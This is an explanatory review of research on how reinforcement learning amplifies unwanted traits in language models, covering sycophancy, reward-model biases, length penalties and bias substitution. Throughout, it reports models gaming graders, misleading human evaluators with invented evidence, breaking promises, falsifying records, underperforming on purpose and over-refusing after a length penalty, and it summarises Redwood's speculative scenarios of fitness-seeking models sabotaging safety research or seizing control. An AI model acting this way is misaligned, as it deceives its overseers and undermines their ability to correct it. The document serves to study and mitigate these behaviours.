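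*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) sets the division aside in another way, by treating alignment as a single problem of generalising from the training proxy to the true objective. It recommends testing models on held-out proxies (measures not used in training) as well as on new examples of the training proxies. The test with wrong hints did roughly this, but OpenAI's launch evaluations for the GPT-4o update included no such test of sycophancy. Testing on a held-out proxy can reveal a failure, but not what the developer should change to fix it.

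### Choosing what to change

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* offers a practical way to settle the dispute by deciding in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. That decision determines whether a failure is labeled inner or outer misalignment, so the developer knows where to look first.

With flattery, the fault is in the reward. Collecting more of the same clicks would give a more precise estimate of users' preference for agreement, and the model would learn that preference better. The boat's reward also needed fixing. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. They warned that the last approach could carry over a bad lesson, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving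 the road as a minor fault where the stakes are higher.

The training data is the place to look for the fault in the coin case. Hint-following is harder to fix with more varied data, probably because the arithmetic was hard for so small a model to learn, whereas reaching a visible coin was easy for the CoinRun agent. Counterexamples can discourage a shortcut only if they stop it from improving the model's score, as the least reliable hints did, or if the model can learn the intended behaviour instead.

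A developer could also change a reward that was already correct. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait. With hints that are right 75% of the time, matching the hint starts with an advantage of 0.67 over the other options, so a penalty on every matching answer would have to exceed 0.67 to remove it. But with a penalty above 1, a correct answer that matched the hint would score lower than a wrong answer that didn't. At 90% reliability, the usable range narrows to between 0.87 and 1.

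Removing the goblins required changes to both the reward and the training data. If a developer had labelled the problem "outer misalignment" and corrected only the reward, the next model would still have trained on examples containing the creatures, as GPT-5.5 did.

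## Could the amplified trait be a dangerous one?

The goblins were harmless, but other amplified traits might not be. The most worrying traits are those that help with almost any task, such as persistence, skill at persuading whoever judges the work, and a habit of working out what the grader wants. Many different rewards could strengthen such a trait at the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 equally common kinds of task. Mentioning goblins raises the reward by 0.5 on one kind and makes no difference on the others, so its average advantage is 0.005. Guessing what the grader will check raises the reward by only 0.05, but does so on every kind of task, so its average advantage is ten times as large. Correcting one faulty reward would end the advantage of goblins but remove only 1% of the advantage of guessing. (This assumes that the model has one general habit of guessing,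 not 100 separate ones.)

Persistence has already caused trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, paused access, and restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring. OpenAI explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one would be 2% in a 20-step task and 63% in a 1,000-step task. This is evidence that persistence can do harm, but because OpenAI wanted a persistent model, it isn't evidence that selection amplified the trait by accident.

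In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extends the argument from training to competition between companies. An AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so he expects it to perform better generally. Companies would then copy the more successful agents, and over many generations the population would become more deceptive and power-seeking. He calls this scenario speculative and far from certain. It also depends on lawbreaking being profitable after penalties. If an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and the penalty for getting caught is 100, breaking the rule is profitable only if the agent gets caught less than a tenth of the time. Better enforcement could therefore make selection favor agents that obey the law.

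*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, focuses on what the trained model might want. It uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation, such as wanting a high reward on the current task or wanting developers to deploy the model. Redwood considers these motives plausible because they are simple and would have served the model well throughout training.

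### Training for approval

When human approval is the reward, a model can earn it by persuasion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) for the worry that RLHF, which is supposed to control AI, might deceive people into believing that they are in control. They tested a modest version of this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

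People judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and could run their own tests on the programs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
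|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the two models but barely made the models more accurate. One model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The other wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests even when the code was wrong.

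Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found a serious problem with the question-answering task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The passages were cut so short during training that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but had almost no information about whether the answer was right.

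They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages, and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it did not get worse as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result.

The original researchers told their critics, Chandna and colleagues, that they limited the evaluators' information by design, because human evaluators often face the same limits. The critics reply that the paper never mentions this. But the critics reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with people, so their more accurate model may also have become more convincing when it was wrong. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 experiment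 is reasonable evidence of what can happen when the judge can't check the answer, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

In a later paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. Like the earlier judges, they couldn't check the facts, because they didn't see the product description, biography or news article behind the messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

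The table gives results for the version with comments. GPT-4o compared each message with its source to look for harmful content.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
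| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative rise was in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which increased by 189%, from about 17 posts to 49 across 1,024 test articles. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose only from about 9 pitches to 13, which could easily be chance. The optimisation was light, since each training example was the better of only two messages and the models trained on the data once.

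In one example, a trained model described a phone-watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths when the article's figure was at least 78. These statements are false, but they could come from a habit of adding specific details, with no intention to deceive.

El and Zou found that models which gained more approval usually also produced more harmful content, but this doesn't establish that the falsehoods caused the approval. Llama's posts, for example, became more popular while containing less disinformation. A direct test would remove the false claim from a message and ask the audience to choose again. El and Zou did show that the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated audiences to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

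### Models that respond to the grader

A model might also learn to think about the grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 from training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. It became more common during this training in both capability tests and alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as lying. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise.

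In a simple example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4. A stray block of text in the prompt had indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

Such examples can't show how common the behaviour is, and a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, therefore changed the model's beliefs and measured its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

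The researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code, while the company's leadership prefers single ones. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents describe only the preferences, never how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no example to imitate.

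If $R$ is the share of programs with a feature $f$, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f,\text{ leadership doesn't})-R(\text{leadership wants } f,\text{ grader doesn't}).$$

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The preferences need to be opposed because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model trying to please its users could then look like one trying to please the grader.

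Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at four o3 checkpoints, again before any safety training, using three harmless features of coding style and 14 coding task sets. The average gap grew over training whenever the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The rise was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

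They then applied the method to honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but can't finish the task without it. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
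|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers trained it on the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it much less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior much more, even though the same documents said that leadership preferred the opposite. In a second test, which involved falsifying records, the gap between copies was also much larger for the late checkpoint.

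To check the method on models with known preferences, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right one in nearly all comparisons. However, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to weak training and partly to the original model's existing preference for the grader. The documents might also be biased towards the grader in some unnoticed way, but that couldn't explain a change between o3 checkpoints, since the researchers used the same documents throughout.

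They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. On one harmless choice of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points without this training to 86 with it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had probably learned something broader than a few tricks.

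This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can strengthen a potentially dangerous trait that nobody requested, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model wouldn't prove that the model lacks the trait.

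Reports from other developers and evaluators are consistent with this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

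### Limits on amplification

Selection can amplify a trait only if the trait already exists and either earns reward or occurs alongside it. Reasoning about graders clearly occurs. It appeared in 30–32% of responses from two o3 checkpoints in tests designed to provoke it. Some evidence suggests that it can also earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's training reward fell when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader.

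But a model can think about the grader without cheating, just as a person given a vague assignment may ask what the grader is looking for. OpenAI found that successful reward hacking stayed very low over the part of o3's training it studied, even as metagaming increased. In one alignment test, misaligned actions fluctuated but did not rise significantly overall. OpenAI also found no sign of the malicious personas that other researchers had seen in models trained on bad advice.

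Later training can also push against a trait. The table compares the late o3 checkpoint with the version that OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
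| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | n/a | n/a |

The first row shows a large improvement, though OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the intended reasons or merely stopped writing about the grader. The result in the second row got worse. Safety training evidently can reverse an unwanted trait, but success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models, but gives no figures. Misbehaviour would be expected to fall if models were becoming better aligned, but also if they were getting better at recognising what graders reward, which is why Højmark and colleagues consider good test scores poor evidence against reward-seeking. However, if both good and bad behaviour count as signs of reward-seeking, no ordinary test could provide evidence against it. Their method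 avoids this problem in principle, since a model that follows its developers should side with them whatever it believes about the grader. Measuring the gap in o3 before and after safety training would be a useful next step.

Laboratory effects may also be much weaker in normal use. El and Zou used small models and simulated customers, and many of the alignment tests put models in contrived situations. In a sample of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, or about 300 per million replies. The ChatGPT rate includes only reasoning that the model wrote down. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in real use. However, o3 is a commercial model, so an artificial training setup can't explain the rise in reward-seeking during its training.

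### From pleasing the grader to seeking power

In these experiments, nobody observed a model with a stable, long-term aim of gaining power. A model that pursues such an aim while pretending to cooperate is usually called a schemer. Redwood considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in several ways. People can often give them what they want without giving up much, they may care only about their own current task, and they are likely to misbehave in ways that developers notice.

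A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to a long-term aim, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two. If both motives led to the same responses in training, they would earn the same reward, so selection could make both more common but wouldn't favour either. If one reward-seeking response in 1,000 came from a long-term aim at the start, the proportion would still be one in 1,000 at the end. For the same reason, the reward wouldn't remove the long-term aim.

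Redwood worries that such an aim could instead arise after training, perhaps by chance or because someone gives the model a very ambitious task. One copy of the model might then pass the aim to others through shared memory or shared text. As a precedent, Redwood cites a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, though that example shows a strange persona spreading rather than a model pursuing a plan. Redwood also suggests that outsiders could bribe fitness-seekers, and that extremely capable ones might take control by force to secure their reward. It acknowledges that its analysis is speculative and that much of it may be wrong.

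Another of Redwood's concerns doesn't require the AI to have a long-term aim. Developers increasingly use AI for their own research, and a fitness-seeker would try to do well only on what someone might check. Developers can check progress in AI capabilities relatively easily, by running an experiment and seeing whether a score goes up, but it is much harder to check whether a safety plan would work. Fitness-seekers might therefore speed up capabilities research while producing safety research that looks sound but isn't. The nearest experimental evidence is the 2024 question-answering study, whose reward model couldn't check the answers.

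## Can an unwanted trait be found and removed without raising another?

A developer who suspects that a reward favors a particular trait can check before training starts by adding the trait to a response and scoring it again, as in the earlier example of the compliment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as structure, length, jargon and vagueness in this way to test reward models and language models that act as judges. The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. The miscalibration rate, which measures how far the models' preferences diverge from people's, was above 50% for vagueness and jargon.

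This test finds only traits that raise the score. In the earlier maths example, restating the question doesn't raise an answer's mark, but the habit spreads anyway. To catch it, the developer has to compare the average reward of ordinary responses with and without the trait, prompt by prompt. Neither the test nor this comparison covers a trait that spreads from another setting, as the goblins did from the Nerdy personality, so developers also need to measure traits during training.

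### Tracking traits during training

Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning, not only in the finished model. This can take a lot of samples. For a rise from 20% to 23% of responses to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint needs about 1,400 responses. A rise from 1% to 1.2% needs about 20,000.

They tested how accurate such tracking can be on the internal features of Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Before training, they ranked the sparse autoencoder's features by their correlation with reward. They followed 15 of them: the five with the most positive correlations, the five with the most negative, and five near zero as controls. They ran 20 updates in each of three runs. For each update, they used the Price equation to calculate the change in each feature, then compared the result with the change observed in fresh samples. The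 calculated and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, so the calculation got the direction and approximate size of the changes right.

The match depended partly on freezing the earlier layers in this version of the experiment. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that freezing them may be impractical in realistic training. Without it, a fixed measurement can drift from the concept it was meant to track, so developers would have to recalibrate it between checkpoints.

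The choice of features is a bigger limitation for safety. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and the researchers considered only those active in at least 10% of samples, so they would have excluded a dangerous habit that appeared in 1% of responses. They also didn't need to know what any of the 15 features meant. The experiment is good evidence that developers can account for changes in a trait they have chosen to track, at least in a small model, but it doesn't help them decide which traits to track.

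### Looking for traits that nobody has named

OpenAI noticed the goblins because a researcher happened to have seen a few. Several groups have tried to make such discoveries depend less on luck.

*BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in language models that judge other models' answers. It has the judge elaborate on its own mistaken reasoning, which tends to bring out further errors, and a second model lists the biases it finds in these explanations. The procedure then merges duplicates and removes known biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six ways a policy might exploit one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty.

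*UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for surface features that predict which response won. It recovered known cues such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals without those cues being specified in advance. But on one of the six subsets it tested, none of its 95 candidate features held up. The subset may contain no such cue, or it may contain one the method can't express.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises an audit that found stranger preferences in Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model. The auditors rewrote responses to add or remove a feature without changing their length, then scored them with the reward model and with a strong language model as judge. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward but lowered the judge's score, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

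Automated search is useful because it can find biases that a developer probably wouldn't have thought to test for, such as one involving triple spaces. But the auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model. Searching the reward model will also miss traits that earn no reward themselves, such as restating the question.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

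Once a developer has found a trait that the reward favours, the most direct remedy is to deduct points for it. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the deduction must be to stop optimisation from making the trait more common.

Optimisation multiplies a trait's odds by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average $e^{\beta r}$ with the trait to the average without it. Deducting $\lambda$ from every response with the trait multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The odds therefore stay the same when

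$$\frac{m_1e^{-\beta\lambda}}{m_0}=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda^\star=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

The maximum is there because no deduction is needed if training would make the trait less common anyway.

In the maths example at $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 2.031 and $m_0$ is 1.859, so the penalty is about 0.088, on a scale where a pass is worth 1. The penalty keeps restatement at 20% of responses instead of letting it rise to 21.5%. Training still raises the pass rate from 52% to about 74.5%, which is 0.1 percentage points lower than it would be without the penalty. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase the trait, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would produce without it.

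The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. At $\beta=3$ it is only 0.055, and a developer who kept the old value of 0.088 would reduce restatement to 18.5%. The developer might want that for a bad habit, but not for a harmless one that accompanies good work.

The sycophancy penalty applies only when the user is wrong, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so the developer must know which prompts contain mistakes. The formula also gives a different penalty for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty that stops the increase on average, though agreement could then rise on some prompts and fall on others. Either version only holds sycophancy at the base model's level.

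The penalty also needs something to detect agreement, such as a language model acting as judge, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose that agreeing responses start at 50%, that each earns 1 point more than a correction, and that $\beta=3$. The right penalty is then 1. If the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, perhaps because the agreement is only implied, those responses escape the penalty and their weight grows twentyfold. Agreement rises to 74% of responses, while the detector reports that it has fallen to 23%. (Without any penalty, it would have risen to 95%.)

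Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Their result supports penalties in general, but it doesn't show that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one does.

### Controlling length without rewarding bad short answers

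Length is harder to penalise than flattery, because every response has a length and some questions need long answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that subtracting a length term from the reward worsened task performance at every strength they tried.

They attribute this to a shortcut, since a model can raise its score by being brief whether or not it does the task well. GRPO can make the problem worse. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, they normally cause no update, but with a length penalty the shortest one scores highest. Because GRPO rescales the differences in score by their spread, a very weak penalty pushes the model towards short wrong answers as hard as a strong one does.

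Li and colleagues multiply instead of subtracting. If a response has length $\ell$ and the average length in its group is $\bar\ell$, the new reward is

$$\hat R=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

With $\alpha=0.33$, the value the researchers chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one of twice the average keeps 60%, and one of half the average keeps 86%. An answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0, however short it is. Because the method compares lengths within each group, it doesn't penalize the model for hard questions, which draw long answers. To set $\alpha$, they ran a short trial and took the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stayed above its group's average reward.

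The table shows results on two tests in which a language model judges chat answers. The reward model in these runs was the same version of Skywork-Reward-V2 in which the auditors found the preference for triple spaces.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
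| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Standard training doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers. The rescaled reward left the length almost unchanged and produced a slightly higher score, so most of the extra length was evidently unnecessary. The method also worked when a checker supplied the reward. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way scored 60.1% on a hard maths competition with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after standard training. On one coding test it scored slightly lower than it did after standard training (41.6 against 42.4) but used about a third fewer tokens.

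Correcting too strongly still did harm. With $\alpha=1$, answers became much shorter but were little better than the original model's. The main results cover only scores and length, so they don't show whether another trait, such as overconfidence, also changed.

### When removing one bias raises another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a developer corrects one bias, there is a general danger that the policy will exploit another correlated with it. They call this reward bias substitution.

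In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, for 600 updates each time. They then tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions without answer options), and checked whether the models abandoned correct answers when a user objected.

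| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17%, but it also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty did not have this effect, so the penalty caused it. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

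Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as a shift from length to confidence. Earlier research found that reward models favour confident answers, and shortening answers tends to remove hedging. But the table is stronger evidence of the harm than of this interpretation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43 because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only 4. The researchers didn't test whether confident answers earned more reward in these runs, and they didn't count refusals. The penalty may mainly have made the model worse at recalling facts in free-form answers, which in their terms would be closer to overcorrection than to substitution.

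### Why a correction can affect other traits

A simplified version of their theory explains how substitution could happen. Suppose that the reward is the sum of a response's length, confidence and quality, that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that only quality matters to the developer. KL-penalised training raises the average of each trait by $\beta$ times its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward then changes the other two by

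$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence}),\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality}),$$

compared with training on the uncorrected reward. If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises confidence by half a standard deviation at $\beta=1$. The reward for length had been holding confidence down, much as OpenAI's primary reward signal had held sycophancy in check before the GPT-4o update.

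This is the breeder's correlated response again, so correcting one trait can raise or lower another. With a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would lower confidence, and with no correlation it would leave confidence unchanged. Nothing in the mathematics requires another trait to rise, although Lamparth and colleagues write of "redirected" pressure, which suggests a fixed amount that has to go somewhere. Their definition of substitution covers any change in another unwanted trait, even a decrease, when quality fails to improve. In the example they use to prove that substitution can occur, the second unwanted trait becomes less common.

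The relevant covariances are those among the responses of the model being trained. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of fixed responses from other sources, whose covariances may differ. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a benchmark can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. They construct four starting models for which the benchmark results are identical but the training outcomes differ.

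The proof shows that benchmarks can fail, but not that they usually do. In a study the researchers cite, a reward model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance under reinforcement learning. The proof also doesn't apply if the benchmark responses come from the starting model and the developer knows $\beta$. The developer can then reweight the responses by $e^{\beta r}$ to estimate the result directly, although the estimate is unreliable if training concentrates on responses that the sample rarely includes.

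### How general is bias substitution?

The training experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of prompts, with the subtractive penalty that Li and colleagues found harmful at every strength. Their rescaled reward shortened answers under the same reward model without lowering chat scores, so part of the damage may come from the form of the penalty. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues trained different models and did not report TriviaQA accuracy or confidence.

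The sycophancy results also count against a strong version of the claim. A length penalty made no significant difference to sycophancy in the training runs, though there was reason to expect an increase. Across 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The penalty may have made no significant difference because the model already gave in to objections so often that there was little room for an increase. Giving in to an objection may also be too different from endorsing bad behaviour for the same link with length to apply.

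They also retested two published corrections for length, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. One correction fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. It cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but within individual prompts, where the selection takes place, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The chosen responses were significantly worse than those chosen without the correction for two of the five reward models and significantly better for two. The other correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen responses for four of them.

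A low overall correlation is therefore a poor sign that a correction has worked, and some corrections are better than others. But the researchers did not measure other unwanted traits in this experiment, so it can't show that another bias replaced length.

Their survey of 30 published corrections has a similar limit. None of the papers reported enough to establish that a correction had removed one bias without changing another. Quality fell in some setting for five of the corrections, two of them only in the researchers' own retests. For twelve others, quality improved after optimisation, but the papers didn't report enough about other traits. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that the corrections failed. The closest independent case is a length penalty that another group tried on three models. Quality still declined late in training, and the models became overcautious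 and refused too much, but the group didn't compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

Substitution is a plausible risk, with one fairly good demonstration of harm, but nobody knows how common it is. Developers should still run the recommended check, which is to optimise against the corrected reward with at least two different starting models and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Lamparth and colleagues say that a clean result covers only the traits that were measured.

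### Changing the training instead of the reward

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and optimise less, but this limits wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. In the maths example, reducing $\beta$ from 3 to 1 lowers the share of answers that restate the question from 22.8% to 21.5%, but also lowers the pass rate from 96% to 75%. The penalty of 0.055 would have kept restatement at 20% while lowering the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Stopping early makes more sense when the harm appears late, as in the earlier example of three responses, where quality peaked near $\beta=22$. To know when to stop, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward.

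Filtering the training data can keep a model from picking up a trait from text, which is why OpenAI removed creature words after it found the goblins. But incomplete filtering may achieve little. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on data with different shares of insecure code. On questions that resembled the insecure code, the models trained on 20% misbehaved almost as often as those trained on 90%. A developer would have to filter out 97% of the bad examples to reduce their share from 90% to 20%.

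Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. Developers remove the instruction when they use the model. In 2025 Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Once the instruction was removed, the model answered in English but in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the same idea to reward hacking. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

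That last figure is the main drawback, because the method limits how far a trait spreads but does not stop the rewarded behaviour. The trait may also return when a prompt resembles the instruction. This happened in a GPT-4.1 model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code requested by users for teaching. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model, such requests did not help at all.

Preventive steering aims to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) computed "persona vectors" by taking a model's average internal activity when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtracting its average activity when it doesn't. Adding the vector during fine-tuning supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise teach, so there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Developers then remove the vector before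 using the model. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, preventive steering limited increases in malice, sycophancy and made-up facts, and did less damage to general ability than subtracting the vector after training.

Both methods require someone to name the trait first, and their side effects need more testing. Chen and colleagues tested for loss of general ability mainly with MMLU, which can miss such losses. The length penalty appeared to do no harm on MMLU, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points.
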